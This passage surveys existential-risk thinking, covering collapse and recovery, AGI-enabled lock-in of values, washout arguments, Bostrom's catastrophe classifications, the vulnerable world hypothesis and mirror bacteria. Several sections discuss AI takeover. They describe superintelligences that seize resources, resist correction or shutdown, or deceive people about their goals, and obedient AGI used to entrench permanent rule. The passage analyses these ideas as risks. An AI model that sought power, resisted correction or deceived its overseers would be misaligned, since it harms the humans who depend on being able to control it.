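A recovery lasting 8,500 years would not in itself make the loss permanent. If natural hazards had a 1 in 200,000 chance of ending humanity each year, which is pessimistic for a species that has already survived about 200,000 years, the chance of extinction during the recovery would be only about 4 per cent. The larger doubt is whether each stage of the recovery would happen at all. Jehn's estimate assumes favourable conditions, such as the warm, stable climate in which people in several parts of the world took up farming after the last ice age. If a collapse came with lasting damage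 to the climate, survivors might fail at this first stage, the return to farming. Jehn expects survivors to get back to pre-industrial levels if the Earth is not too badly damaged, but is quite uncertain whether they would get further.

Historical collapses are weaker evidence than they seem, for both optimists and pessimists. The anthropologist Joseph Tainter, cited in Sabin Roman's *Theories and Models*, defines collapse as a rapid and significant loss of a society's established level of socio-political complexity. A state can collapse in this sense while its people go on farming. Luke Kemp, whose book *Goliath's Curse* is covered in Grist, writes that a peasant in Spain may hardly have noticed the fall of Rome. Ord points out that the Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of Europe's people without ending its civilisation. Societies can therefore absorb enormous losses, but none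 of the collapses was global, so people elsewhere kept crops, skills and institutions that could later spread back. Riris and colleagues also found that populations recovered faster if they had often declined before, and modern civilisation has little experience of such declines.

Another way to lose the future would be an endless cycle of collapse and recovery. Bostrom observes that this would need an unusual cause, strong enough to destroy civilisation everywhere but too weak to kill everyone. It would also have to recur each time people rebuilt to a certain level, whatever their circumstances. A dangerous technology that every advanced society discovers might fit this description. Each cycle would also use up more of the accessible fuel, so a civilisation that could recover from one collapse might not recover from several.

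### The mechanisms of lock-in

A tyranny could be permanent without a shortage of coal, because its rulers would actively prevent recovery. The standard treatment of how they might succeed is *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people. The paper defines a feature of society as locked in at some time if, before then, there was notable uncertainty about how it would turn out in the long run and, afterwards, far fewer outcomes remain likely. MacAskill prefers this to defining lock-in as a state that nobody can leave, because the rulers in the central cases could change course but never will.

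Death has always limited how long a ruler could last. After Stalin died in 1953, his successors dismantled much of his system of terror. MacAskill imagines Stalin instead uploading his mind, or training an AI to imitate him closely, and then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. Treatments that stopped ageing could also let biological rulers stay in power far longer. They would make power more attractive too, since its holders could expect to enjoy it for longer.

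A ruler who never died might still change their values, so permanent rule by one person would not be enough to make those values permanent. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, the economist Robin Hanson (2022) points out that cities, firms and nations can last indefinitely, yet their values often change greatly, as do those of individuals during their lives.

Digital storage might make a loss permanent. Suppose a computer keeps three copies of some instructions, compares them regularly and corrects any copy that disagrees with the other two. If the chance of an error at a given point in one copy is one in a million between checks, the chance that at least two copies are wrong there is about three in a trillion. With five copies, the chance that a majority are wrong is about one in a hundred thousand trillion. Because errors become rare so quickly as copies are added, Holden Karnofsky, in *Weak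 point in most important century: lock-in*, thinks a largely digital society could remain stable for billions of years.

The calculation covers only independent errors, but a design flaw could affect every copy at once. Hanson adds that software "rots", meaning that a program may stop working properly as the systems around it change, even if nobody alters the program itself. Values face a similar problem, because old instructions need interpreting in new circumstances. The proposed solution is to keep the original AGI as well as its instructions. Its successors could learn and change, and the rulers could reload the original from time to time to check whether the successors still held its goals. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution. But the original would know nothing of what had happened since it was stored, and would have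 to learn a great deal before its judgement was useful. That learning might change its values, just as it might change those of its successors.

People could also make values permanent in living minds. Parents or governments might choose the preferences of the next generation, and believers might alter their own brains so that no evidence could shake their faith. MacAskill thinks the citizens of a future dictatorship would probably support it sincerely, because someone would have designed them to. Such a regime would hardly need surveillance. The same techniques could entrench a democracy's moral errors if each generation used them to make its children agree with it.

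Rulers have also depended on other people to carry out their orders. In February 1917 the Tsar's government fell when soldiers in Petrograd joined the crowds they had orders to suppress. Machines built to obey a particular constitution would not mutiny out of sympathy, and they could stop anyone from building machines with other loyalties. Two countries could use the same method to make a treaty permanently binding, if each could verify what the other's machines would do. All this assumes that people can give an AGI a goal and be sure that it keeps that goal as it learns. If they cannot, the machines might stop obeying the constitution.

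Foreign powers have ended some of the worst regimes. Allied armies destroyed the Nazis' "thousand-year Reich" after twelve years. In Cambodia, Pol Pot was still purging his party when the Vietnamese army drove him from power in 1979. A regime that ruled the whole world would have no foreign power to overthrow it. It would be a singleton, Bostrom's term for a world order with a single decision-making power at the top. At technological maturity, no new invention could upset it either. MacAskill notes that any world government, even one that was not a dictatorship, would lose the pressure to change that comes from competition.

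It is less clear how the world would reach that condition. In *On What We Owe the Future, Part 3*, the philosopher Eric Schliesser observes that a key premise of *AGI and Lock-in* is that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up the institution that enforces the lock-in. The danger would then come only after something close to world peace. MacAskill offers another route, in which one country or alliance gains a small lead in AI and rapid improvement turns that lead into dominance. Hanson is sceptical that any one power would pull so far ahead. Several rival powers could each lock in their own values, but only if none could conquer the others.

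Whoever first claimed a star system might be able to keep it, because star systems may be much easier to defend than to attack. An attacker would have to cross many light years in plain view, aim at targets whose last known positions were years out of date, and perhaps pass through a cloud of dust that would be lethal at close to the speed of light. MacAskill thinks defenders would more likely than not have the advantage. He also estimates that sending small probes to every star system in the galaxy, and to other galaxies, would take only minutes or hours of the sun's total energy output. Space might therefore be divided up soon after AGI arrives, in a way that reflects who was richest or strongest at that moment.

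But societies could still change within fixed borders, and MacAskill accepts that ideas could spread even after conquest had become impossible. Distance could also weaken a central regime, because its orders would take years to reach its settlements. The regime would have to trust that the settlers' values stayed the same, which brings back the problem of copying. Hanson also expects any civilisation from Earth to meet aliens in roughly a billion years, and it would then have rivals again.

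### The claim that effects wash out

Some philosophers doubt that anything people do now could predictably affect the distant future. In their view, later events will swamp or cancel the effects of present actions, as ripples in a pond die away. Schwitzgebel, in *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism*, gives three arguments that nobody can be justified in expecting an action to have a non-negligible positive influence a billion or more years from now:

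- any action might have infinitely many good and bad effects, which would overwhelm its finite effects in a calculation of expected value;
- nobody can reasonably guess which actions are more likely to turn out well over such a period;
- even if someone could, the chance of the good effect lasting would become negligible as the uncertainties multiplied over time.

In a shorter article for The Latecomer, Schwitzgebel allows guesses about the next hundred years, and perhaps the next thousand.

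The argument from infinite effects seems to prove too much. If infinite effects outweigh everything finite, they also outweigh the good that a vaccine will do next year. Schwitzgebel avoids this by ignoring the far future, but that is a rule for making decisions and does not show that effects disappear. The third argument is stronger, because an effect with a 1 per cent chance of being cancelled in each century has almost no chance of lasting a billion years.

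Lock-in would matter because it could make that cancellation less likely. MacAskill compares history to a roulette wheel, whose ball moves unpredictably for a while and then settles in one slot. He expects events this century to remove about a third of the variance in how good the future might be, mostly through causes other than extinction or an AI takeover. That figure is only his own estimate, but the roulette comparison shows that past upheaval need not continue. The comparison doesn't answer Schwitzgebel's second argument, because an effect could be permanent without anyone knowing whether it was good. Schwitzgebel applies that doubt even to human extinction.

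Many people who believe that effects wash out make an exception for extinction. MacAskill replies that they cannot easily make one for a takeover by AI. The AI systems would probably go on to build a civilisation of their own, so the takeover would be a long-term loss only if that civilisation was worse than a human one. Anyone prepared to make that comparison has already accepted that an event this century could predictably change how good the future is, as well as whether it has anyone in it. (Whether improving such a future matters as much as preventing catastrophe is a separate dispute.)

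History gives some support to both sides. Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, killed about 200,000 people between 1209 and 1229, and by 1350 the sect had disappeared from Europe for good. But the religious unity that the crusade was meant to protect broke up in the Reformation. People have often destroyed a way of life forever, but have had much less success preserving one. MacAskill's best example of preservation is the US Constitution, which has kept some of its framers' values in force, in modified form, for more than two centuries.

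### Permanent or merely long

A regime could make its rule permanent in stages. MacAskill describes a world government that can hold power for 10 years and uses that time to secure the next 20, then the next 40, and so on, which he calls "lock-in escape velocity". The decisive moment could therefore come before the technology for permanent control exists.

Whether such a regime would last forever depends on its hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that it ends, given that it has survived so far. If *h(s)* is the hazard rate at time *s*, the chance of surviving until time *t* is

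*S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ h(s) ds)*

A regime with a constant hazard rate (its risk of ending) of 1 per cent a year has a 37 per cent chance of lasting a century but only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting a thousand years. MacAskill notes in the *Better Futures* series (2025) that a regime has some chance of lasting forever only if its total hazard over all future time is finite. This requires the hazard rate to fall faster than 1/*t*.

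If MacAskill's world government has a 10 per cent chance of falling in each of its ever longer terms, it has a 35 per cent chance of surviving ten terms, or 10,230 years, and a 12 per cent chance of surviving twenty, or more than 10 million years. It will still fall eventually. If the chance of falling instead halves with each term, from 10 per cent to 5, then 2.5, and so on, the chance that it never falls is about 81 per cent. The two regimes would be very hard to tell apart during the first 70 years, which the first has a 73 per cent chance of surviving and the second an 83 per cent chance.

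A regime's age is therefore poor evidence that it is permanent. The Kim family has ruled North Korea since 1948, but if dynasties had a constant 4 per cent chance of falling each year, about one in 23 would last that long, and history has had many dynasties. Showing by observation alone that the annual risk was below one in a million would take about three million years.

Better evidence would come from the causes of past downfalls. We can ask whether the rulers still age, whether their forces could refuse an order, whether any rival remains outside their control, and whether a new generation could come to want something else. People could investigate some of this before a takeover, for example by testing whether AI systems keep their goals through repeated retraining. The attack on a distant star system cannot be tested. A list of causes drawn from history would also omit dangers that no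 regime has yet faced, and even a small remaining risk matters if it never shrinks. At a constant risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, a regime would last 10,000 years on average and almost certainly fall within a million.

Ten thousand years of tyranny would be terrible on any view, but whether it would be an existential catastrophe depends on how much of the future it takes up. It would be half of a 20,000-year future but a negligible part of one lasting billions of years. Greaves's preferred definition also requires that the takeover be likely to last, so calling it an existential catastrophe would require evidence that permanence is at least about as likely as not.

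## The kinds of failure and the dangers of sudden technological change

A disaster that kills everyone within weeks and a tyranny that lasts for most of the future would both be existential catastrophes, but people would have to do very different things to prevent them. In 2002 Bostrom sorted such outcomes into four classes, borrowing two of the names from T. S. Eliot's line that the world ends "not with a bang but a whimper":

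- **Bangs:** a relatively sudden disaster, accidental or deliberate, makes Earth-originating intelligent life extinct.
- **Crunches:** human life continues, but humanity permanently loses the chance to become posthuman.
- **Shrieks:** some form of posthumanity arrives, but it is an extremely narrow band of what was possible and desirable.
- **Whimpers:** a posthuman civilisation arises, then gradually and irrevocably loses almost everything that people value.

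Of Bostrom's four kinds of failure, only the bang is defined without reference to posthumanity. In a crunch, the transition to posthumanity never happens. In a shriek, it produces the wrong result, and in a whimper, a good result decays. Some crunches involve no disaster. In the case Bostrom calls "technological arrest", becoming posthuman proves too difficult. Bostrom thought crunches much less likely than bangs, but he gave shrieks a substantial probability.

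### The 2013 classification

In 2013 Bostrom rebuilt the scheme around technological maturity. The new classes correspond roughly to the old ones:

| 2002 | 2013 | What happens in the 2013 version |
|---|---|---|
| Bang | Human extinction | Humanity dies out before technological maturity |
| Crunch | Permanent stagnation | Humanity survives but never reaches maturity |
| Shriek | Flawed realisation | Humanity reaches maturity in a way that irreparably wastes most of the value it could have produced |
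| Whimper | Flawed realisation or subsequent ruination | A good start was bound to decay, or later events ruin good prospects |

If birth rates slowly fell until nobody was left, the 2013 scheme would count this as extinction. The earlier scheme had no place for it, because it would be too slow for a bang, and human life would not continue, as it does in a crunch.

In a larger change, Bostrom now judged a civilisation by what it can do instead of what kind of beings live in it. A mature civilisation must be able to redesign human biology, but it need not do so. If people acquired nearly every feasible technology and then bound themselves to remain human forever, that would have counted as a crunch under his 2002 definition. Under the 2013 definition, it is an existential catastrophe only if it wastes most of the value they could have realised, so classifying it explicitly requires a value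 judgement. Bostrom still suspected that permanently ruling out changes to human biology might be such a catastrophe.

Bostrom acknowledged that flawed realisation and subsequent ruination are partly evaluative categories, whereas extinction and stagnation are purely descriptive. One of his examples of flawed realisation is a rich civilisation of machines that lack consciousness, so nobody enjoys its wealth. In another, a civilisation begins well but contains a fault that dooms it, such as a permanent split into rival factions. Subsequent ruination covers decline that was not built in from the start, caused, for example, by conquest by hostile aliens. He thought this fairly unlikely, because a mature civilisation could have many space colonies and superintelligent advice, and would have few dangerous technologies left to discover.

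### Three hard cases

In a footnote to his list of crunches, Bostrom considered a badly programmed superintelligence that leaves people alive but permanently prevents them from developing further. (He asks there whether it is a "whimper", which is probably a slip.) If the machine were too limited to count as a form of posthumanity, the outcome would be a crunch. Otherwise posthumanity would have arrived as the machine, and the outcome would be a shriek, though the people under the machine's control might notice no difference.

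In the 2013 scheme, the kind of failure depends on what the machine could do. Machines can count as "humanity" in this scheme, and Bostrom says that a civilisation of superintelligent machines would already be mature if it could rapidly invent the technologies it lacked. If a machine with that ability held people back, the result would be a flawed realisation, whereas a weaker machine that only froze progress would produce permanent stagnation.

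A superintelligence that killed everyone is hard to classify, and in 2002 Bostrom listed badly programmed superintelligence under both bangs and shrieks. If the machine survived, intelligent life from Earth would arguably have survived too, and the death of every human would count as a flawed realisation. Greaves requires the surviving life to be sentient, which gives the more natural answer, extinction, if the machine feels nothing. If it were conscious, the classification would depend on how good its existence was. There is a reason not to build the machine under any of these classifications.

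The last case is a transition that goes smoothly but takes eighty years, by which time almost everyone now alive would be dead. In 2002 Bostrom observed that this would be a shriek if much of the value of a posthuman world lay in present people living to join it. The deaths of 150,000 people a day would then be part of an existential disaster already under way. He did not settle whether that condition holds. By 2013 he was counting value over billions of years, a scale on which even a delay of several million years is brief.

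### When attack is easier than defence

In 2002, Bostrom ranked the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first among the bangs, with somebody releasing self-copying machines that consume the biosphere. The defence would be a kind of worldwide immune system made of other machines, which Bostrom thought would be considerably harder to develop than a destructive machine. He therefore expected a period of vulnerability, when the weapon was possible but the defence was not ready. Governments would find the weapon hard to control because its makers would need neither rare isotopes nor large, conspicuous factories.

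He was less worried about accidents. Careful engineers could avoid self-replication, or make the machines depend on a chemical that does not occur in the wild. But military competition might lead states to abandon such precautions. Nuclear reactors cannot destroy the planet, but the same science led to arsenals on hair-trigger alert, which might be launched by mistake and start a war.

The danger during a period of vulnerability depends on how long it lasts and how many people have access to the weapon. Suppose that *N* people could each destroy civilisation, and that each has a probability *p* of doing so in any year. The chance that at least one of them does so within *T* years is

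*1 − (1 − p)ᴺᵀ*

If *p* is one in a million and 10,000 people have access, the chance over ten years is about 10 per cent. With a million people it is above 99.9 per cent. The formula assumes that people act independently and that every attempt succeeds, which would be false of any difficult technology. It still shows why a tiny proportion of destructive people could be enough.

A milder example of defence falling behind comes from biology. Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive virus to control mice accidentally made one that killed all the unvaccinated mice and half of those vaccinated against the original disease. The virus did not affect humans.

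### The urn of inventions

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom extends this reasoning to technology in general. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones are moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it. Nobody has drawn a black one so far, which Bostrom attributes more to luck than to care.

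His main example is an alternative history of the atomic bomb. The physicist Leo Szilard conceived of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Real bombs turned out to need material that is very difficult to produce, but in the alternative history anyone could have made one from glass, metal and a battery. Szilard could not have persuaded his colleagues to keep quiet without telling them why, which would have spread the secret. If the government had closed the physics departments, the students sent home would have wondered what was so dangerous, and some would have worked it out. Several cities would probably have been destroyed before governments had the support to confiscate glass and batteries.

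The vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, people will at some point attain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation has sufficiently left the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition, which describes the present world, has three features:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly oppose.
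- There is no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, particularly when vital national security interests are at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives. Many are largely self-interested, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines "devastation" as anything at least as bad as killing 15 per cent of the world's population, or cutting world output by more than half for over a decade. This threshold is far short of extinction, so the hypothesis could be true without implying an existential catastrophe. Bostrom mentions a separate version of the hypothesis for existential catastrophes. He chose the lower threshold because he wanted to know what would justify drastic increases in policing and global governance, and the death of a billion people might be enough.

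He thinks a technology could make the world vulnerable not only by making destruction easy but also by giving a powerful state an incentive to attack. By the mid-1960s both superpowers could expect to be able to retaliate after a nuclear attack, largely because their submarines were hard to find. A technology that made the submarines easy to track could have given the advantage to whichever side struck first, and each side would have known that the other knew this. Vulnerability can also come from many small harms. If the climate were several times more sensitive to greenhouse gases than it is, ordinary people driving cars and heating houses could together devastate civilisation without intending to.

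The remaining possibility is an accident that nobody foresees. In 1954 American scientists calculated that the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb would yield 6 megatons, or 8 at most, but it yielded 15. Bostrom considers it lucky that the mistake was in this calculation and not in the earlier one about igniting the atmosphere. He limits the category to cases of bad luck, in which even well-coordinated decision-makers would have gone ahead. If the scientists of 1945 had known of a 1 per cent chance of igniting the atmosphere but continued for fear of a German bomb, the main problem would have been the arms race. Solving that problem would require an agreement, while more research would help with unforeseen accidents.

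Bostrom claims only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that the vulnerable world hypothesis is false. The economist Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, was sceptical that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way, and warned against relying too heavily on governance. Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, a talk at the Astera Institute, prefers to ask how vulnerable the world is. In 1900 the great powers could cause enormous destruction but could not threaten human survival. By 1960 they plausibly could, using a sizeable fraction of the world's resources. Nielsen thinks that by 2026 bioengineering had plausibly brought "world-changing destruction" within reach of smaller groups with far fewer resources.

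Treating vulnerability as a matter of degree avoids a weakness of the urn model, in which each ball seems to have a fixed colour. Even the easy atomic bomb would not be a black ball in a world with a cheap and complete defence against it. Bostrom allows for this when he describes vulnerabilities that appear and disappear as technology changes. The model also makes invention look like chance, although people choose what to investigate. Nielsen argues that the number of possible technologies grows so fast that most will never be invented, so it matters which ideas and institutions guide the search. That is encouraging only if the dangerous inventions are avoidable, and one closely related to a very useful technology would be hard to avoid.

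Bostrom lists four ways to stabilise a vulnerable world: restricting technology, changing the range of human motives, much stronger policing, and effective global governance. He sees limited promise in the first two, and stopping invention would itself be permanent stagnation. A policy that prevents a bang might also lead to a shriek, because surveillance and world government risk permanent tyranny, as he had noted in 2013.

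### A decisive lead

Technology that makes destruction easy is dangerous because it gives too many people too much power, but a technology could also be dangerous by giving one person or group more power than everyone else combined. In Bostrom's 2002 example, uploading comes before human-level AI, and an uploaded mind starts improving its own design in the feedback loop that Good described for machines. If this happens suddenly, one person may become superhumanly intelligent while everyone else stays roughly the same. That person could rapidly invent new technologies and might use them to stop anyone else from uploading, which would leave a posthuman world that reflects the preferences of a single egoist.

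The owners of the first superintelligence could gain a similar position by choosing its goals, without having to enhance themselves. Bostrom classes both outcomes as shrieks if the prevailing values allow only a small part of what would have been desirable. In the worst case, he says, the upload's world would be worse than worthless.

Both scenarios depend on speed. If a project is *L* months ahead of its rivals, and capability doubles every *d* months for all of them, the leader is

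*2ᴸᐟᵈ*

times as capable as the rest. With a lead of six months and a doubling time of two years, the advantage is about 19 per cent. If capability doubles every month, the same lead makes the project 64 times as capable. The advantage shrinks if rivals can copy the leader's work, and one leaked design might erase it.

A large advantage in intelligence also does not automatically bring control over factories, territory and armies. Bostrom says only that it "may well" bring correspondingly great power. Hanson's doubt that any one power would pull so far ahead applies here too. Societies with better technology have conquered others before, and Bostrom cites the effect of European ships and weapons on the peoples of the Americas and Australia. But those conquests took generations, and no conqueror ruled the whole world.

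The prospect of an unbeatable lead could be dangerous even if nobody gained one. A state that expected a rival to gain one next year would have a strong reason to attack this year. Preventing such a lead also conflicts with the remedy for technologies that make destruction easy. Restricting a dangerous technology to a few trusted organisations reduces the number of people who could misuse it, but gives those organisations an advantage over everyone else.

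### Powerful systems with mistaken goals

The owners of a superintelligence might not control it. In Bostrom's example, they ask it to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked. This could happen without any malice on the machine's part, because its programmers mistakenly made a subgoal its overriding goal.

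The general argument is that, for a wide range of goals, a system can do better if it has more resources, keeps running and has greater freedom to act. If its goals differ from those of the people around it, it may then take resources they need or resist their attempts to stop it. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that this argument is conditional. Whether a system behaves this way depends on its design and the constraints on it, so it doesn't follow that every capable AI must seek power.

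A faulty system that is weaker than its operators is usually a nuisance, because they can switch it off and correct it. If a system can prevent correction, its first serious mistake may be permanent. For this reason, Bostrom dismissed the popular film scenario of a war between humans and robots of roughly human ability as extremely improbable. But in his own scenario, he openly assumes that the machine's "enormous intellectual advantage" gives it the power to destroy humanity. Much of the disagreement about this danger concerns that assumption.

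Sienicki and Sienicki break the assumption into parts. For an AI failure to end in extinction or permanent collapse, it would typically have to affect the physical world, spread widely, defeat attempts to intervene, and leave no way to survive or recover. Each step needs its own evidence. They also describe a gap between what AI systems can do and what people can control:

*G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)*

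Here *C_AI* stands for the systems' consequential capabilities at time *t*, and *C_control* for society's combined ability to understand, monitor and interrupt them. If capability grows faster than control, the gap widens. But the two quantities have no common unit, so nobody can calculate the gap. A widening gap may still leave an adequate margin of safety, and a gap may already be too large even if it stays constant.

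Nielsen argues that giving a superintelligence the right goals would not be enough. It might discover threats ten or a hundred times faster than people do, including "recipes for ruin", simple and cheap technologies that could end humanity. An obedient machine could find them too, and other people could build versions without its safeguards. Nielsen treats loss of control as a special case of too much destructive power in one place. He compares making AI safe to making matches safe. Societies control fire mainly through building materials, alarms and fire codes. The United States was spending more than $300 billion a year on these measures by 2014.

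Nielsen argues that even if a superintelligence also found defences faster, many of them would still need coordinated action by a whole society, which can act only as fast as its institutions. This is plausible for building codes and vaccination campaigns, but less so for defences that a machine could design and install by itself. Nielsen offers the argument as a guide to intuition and has no measurements of the two speeds.

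### How the list of dangers has changed

Bostrom's first five bangs in 2002, in rough order of probability, were:

1. deliberate misuse of nanotechnology;
2. nuclear war;
3. the shutdown of a computer simulation in which we might be living;
4. a badly programmed superintelligence;
5. a genetically engineered disease.

Bostrom offered the order as a basis for discussion. In 2013 he listed some important risks that researchers might neglect, with machine superintelligence first and nanotechnology second, though he did not present the list as a ranking. In the 2019 paper, his first example of ordinary people causing mass destruction comes from home biology, and nobody has yet built a molecular assembler.

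The idea of a self-replicator without natural enemies has returned in biology. Many of the molecules of life could exist in two forms that mirror each other like left and right hands. Living things use almost only left-handed amino acids and right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) explains that evolution could not produce such an organism, because it would have to reverse all these molecules at once, but that scientists might eventually create one. According to Think Global Health, a few had made this a long-term goal, partly because mirror cells could make mirror molecules for use as medicines.

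In December 2024, 38 scientists from nine countries published a warning in *Science* about mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in natural life. Immune systems evolved to recognise ordinary bacteria, as did the viruses and other predators that limit bacterial populations. Mirror bacteria might evade them all, infect people, animals and plants, and spread through the environment like an invasive species. The scientists urged that nobody create mirror organisms, even with engineered safeguards, unless there is compelling evidence that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. The seventh item on Bostrom's list was "something unforeseen", and mirror bacteria fit that description fairly well, although some biologists had discussed them informally for decades.

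The American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025) reported that one critic, Perrin, found the analysis incomplete and wanted a deeper discussion of how the immune system might respond, what makes bacteria harmful, and the many drugs available. WHO agrees that a few existing antibiotics might work and that researchers should be able to develop new drugs and vaccines, but it expects great difficulty in producing and distributing them in time. Perrin's points also apply mainly to human patients. Nobody could treat all the wild animals and plants that might be affected, some of which people depend on for food.

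The extent of the harm is uncertain. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) describes the 2024 warning as a warning of existential risk, whereas WHO describes "catastrophic harm" as plausible. An argument that the catastrophe would cause extinction would have to show that people could not survive in protected places or find other food.

The warning has led to much official activity. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) records a US workshop on the subject. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life*, which Science Focus dates to March 2026, calls for a global forum to agree on "red lines". The board expects mirror life to be at least a decade away but warns that falling costs could allow more groups to attempt it. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026), written for the research organisation RAND, estimates that it is 10 to 30 years away. Nield's *Scientists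 Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (November 2026) reports on a possible way to detect such organisms.

A ban on mirror life would be much easier to accept than the general halt to invention that Bostrom thought hopeless. Chemists can already make useful mirror molecules without a living mirror cell, so society would give up little. Deciding which earlier research to forbid is harder, since some of the work that could lead to a mirror organism also has medical uses.

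AI has moved from fourth place in 2002 to the centre of the subject. As of late 2026, nobody has built a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, but AI systems already plan, negotiate and pursue tasks over many steps. At the start of the year, Nielsen saw early signs that AI might radically accelerate science. A March 2026 brief in the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Publications* covers AI deception, in which a system misleads people about what it knows, intends or can do. Such deception would make mistaken goals harder to notice. In October, Sienicki and Sienicki judged that research on existing systems can establish particular faults, such as badly specified objectives and failures under unfamiliar conditions. They do not think these findings establish a probability of extinction, because many proposed scenarios depend on capabilities that no system has yet demonstrated.

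## Gradual loss through competition

A posthuman society could lose nearly everything of value without any disaster, attack or mistake. If competition steadily favoured beings who had no use for the things people care about, those things would become rarer and might disappear. In 2002 Bostrom classed this outcome as a "whimper" and thought it probable enough to matter for long-term strategy. The process might take a very long time, but choices made fairly soon could decide whether it happened, because an evolutionary race would be hard to stop once it had begun.

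### The argument in eleven steps

An appendix to the 2002 paper gives the argument as a chain of eleven claims, which Bostrom offers as a suggestive narrative and not as a proof. In outline they are:

1. Evolution on Earth led from simple replicators to human beings. This is weak evidence that evolution tends towards complex life, since observers could exist only where something of the kind had happened.
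2. Human beings are still evolving, but the change takes many generations and so is hard to see.
3. It is slow mainly because people reproduce slowly, with about fifteen years at least between generations.
4. Uploads and machine intelligences could copy themselves almost instantly if they had the resources. They could also redesign themselves as soon as they foresaw what competition would reward, so posthuman evolution could be very fast.
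5. The activities people value may not be the most productive ones. Agents who spent some of their resources on "hobbies" would then be at a disadvantage.
6. These hobbyists could lose in two senses. Their share of all resources might shrink, or their actual possessions might shrink until they died out.
7. With nearly perfect property rights, they would lose only their share. This could still be a whimper if the lost potential was great enough.
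8. Without such rights, more efficient competitors might drive them to extinction.
9. The only way to avoid this may be to direct evolution, by arranging society so that it favours the hobbyists, for example by taxing everyone else.
10. A society that did this alone would eventually lose to societies that did not. Directed evolution may therefore need a singleton, which would have no rivals.
11. A singleton could contain great diversity, but nobody knows whether one will form. If none does, and competition does not happen to favour valuable activities, the result may be an evolutionary whimper.

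*The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004), the fuller version published two years later, illustrates the opening claim with an extreme case. If life had died out on 99.9 per cent of the planets where it arose before intelligent observers evolved, observers would still find themselves on one of the other planets, looking back on a long record of progress. They could infer almost nothing from that record about how often life succeeds. Even if past progress was inevitable, it might not continue. Bostrom wants to undermine confidence in the "Panglossian" view that evolution will go on leading somewhere good, but he does not say that the bad outcome is likely.

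Few people would dispute that copyable minds could evolve quickly. People disagree about whether valuable activities would be a handicap, whether those who pursue them could keep what they own, and whether anything short of a singleton would help.

### Two scenarios

In Bostrom's Mindless Outsourcers scenario, some people upload and make many copies of themselves. Neuroscientists then learn to isolate parts of an uploaded mind, such as its skill with language, and connect them to parts of other minds. An upload can rent one module to do arithmetic instead of knowing arithmetic itself, another to put its thoughts into words, and finally one to make its personal decisions. Uploads that prefer to do their own thinking are less efficient, and over time they lose out to those that outsource. Eventually, modules trading with one another may replace all complete minds.

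Such an economy could be far richer and more intricate than ours and still contain nobody whose welfare mattered. Bostrom compares its large structures to companies and states, which people value only for what they do for the human beings in them. He would not object to silicon minds if they were conscious.

The scenario depends on whether minds can be divided into separate modules with little loss of efficiency. A language module might work well only with the arithmetic module it developed alongside, in which case bundles about the size of a human mind could remain the most efficient arrangement. Bostrom grants this possibility but sees no compelling reason to be confident of it, since the constraints of human neurons shaped human minds. It is also not known whether an efficient system of modules would lack consciousness. The scenario therefore shows that such a loss is possible, but its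 probability would be hard to estimate.

The All-Work-And-No-Fun scenario involves less speculation about consciousness. Minds survive and still feel things, but competition has removed nearly everything they might have enjoyed. Humour, friendship, art and play presumably helped our ancestors to survive and reproduce, but in a different economy the winning strategy might be constant, repetitive work to make tiny improvements in some measure of output.

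One reply is that posthumans might keep joking and dancing to show off. Animals and people do many apparently useless things because they are hard-to-fake signs of fitness. A peacock's tail shows that its owner is fit enough to carry it, and wit or a fine singing voice may do something similar. Bostrom gives three reasons to doubt that this would protect such activities. Many of these displays serve to attract mates, but uploads would reproduce by copying. An auditor who could inspect a mind directly would provide better evidence than a display. And some extravagant displays are worthless in themselves, like the ceremonies in which Kwakiutl chiefs competed by destroying their own wealth.

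### Copying and subsistence

For two centuries incomes have risen because the world economy has grown faster than the population. Bostrom attributes this partly to the biological slowness of human reproduction and partly to most people not wanting as many children as possible. Both conditions could change. The Hutterites, a religious group opposed to birth control, averaged about nine children per woman. An upload would have no childhood. If one upload and all its copies copied themselves once a week, there would be more than 8 billion of them after 33 weeks. Bostrom thinks the doubling time could be "days or less".

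No economy could keep up with exponential population growth for long, even one that expanded into space at the speed of light. After *t* years of expanding in every direction, a civilisation would occupy a sphere with a radius of *t* light years. Its volume would grow as *t³*, and the territory it gained each year would grow as *t²*, but exponential growth eventually overtakes any power of *t*.

To put numbers on this, suppose that a civilisation has already been expanding for 100 years and that its average income is 1,000 times what a mind needs to survive. Let the population double only once a year, and let income be proportional to territory. After another *t* years, average income as a multiple of subsistence is

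*y(t) = 1,000 × (1 + t/100)³ ÷ 2ᵗ*

This falls to 1 after about 10.4 years. Without expansion it would reach 1 after just under 10 years, so expanding through space at the speed of light in all directions delays the fall by about five months. In reality the population would stop growing near that point, because no one could afford the hardware for another copy. Thomas Malthus described this condition, in which population rises until most people have only just enough to live on.

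Better technology could raise the income from each unit of territory and postpone the fall. But Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, points out that if fixed resources can yield only a limited amount of wealth, income per person must eventually stop rising. The last two centuries might then be a short break between two Malthusian ages.

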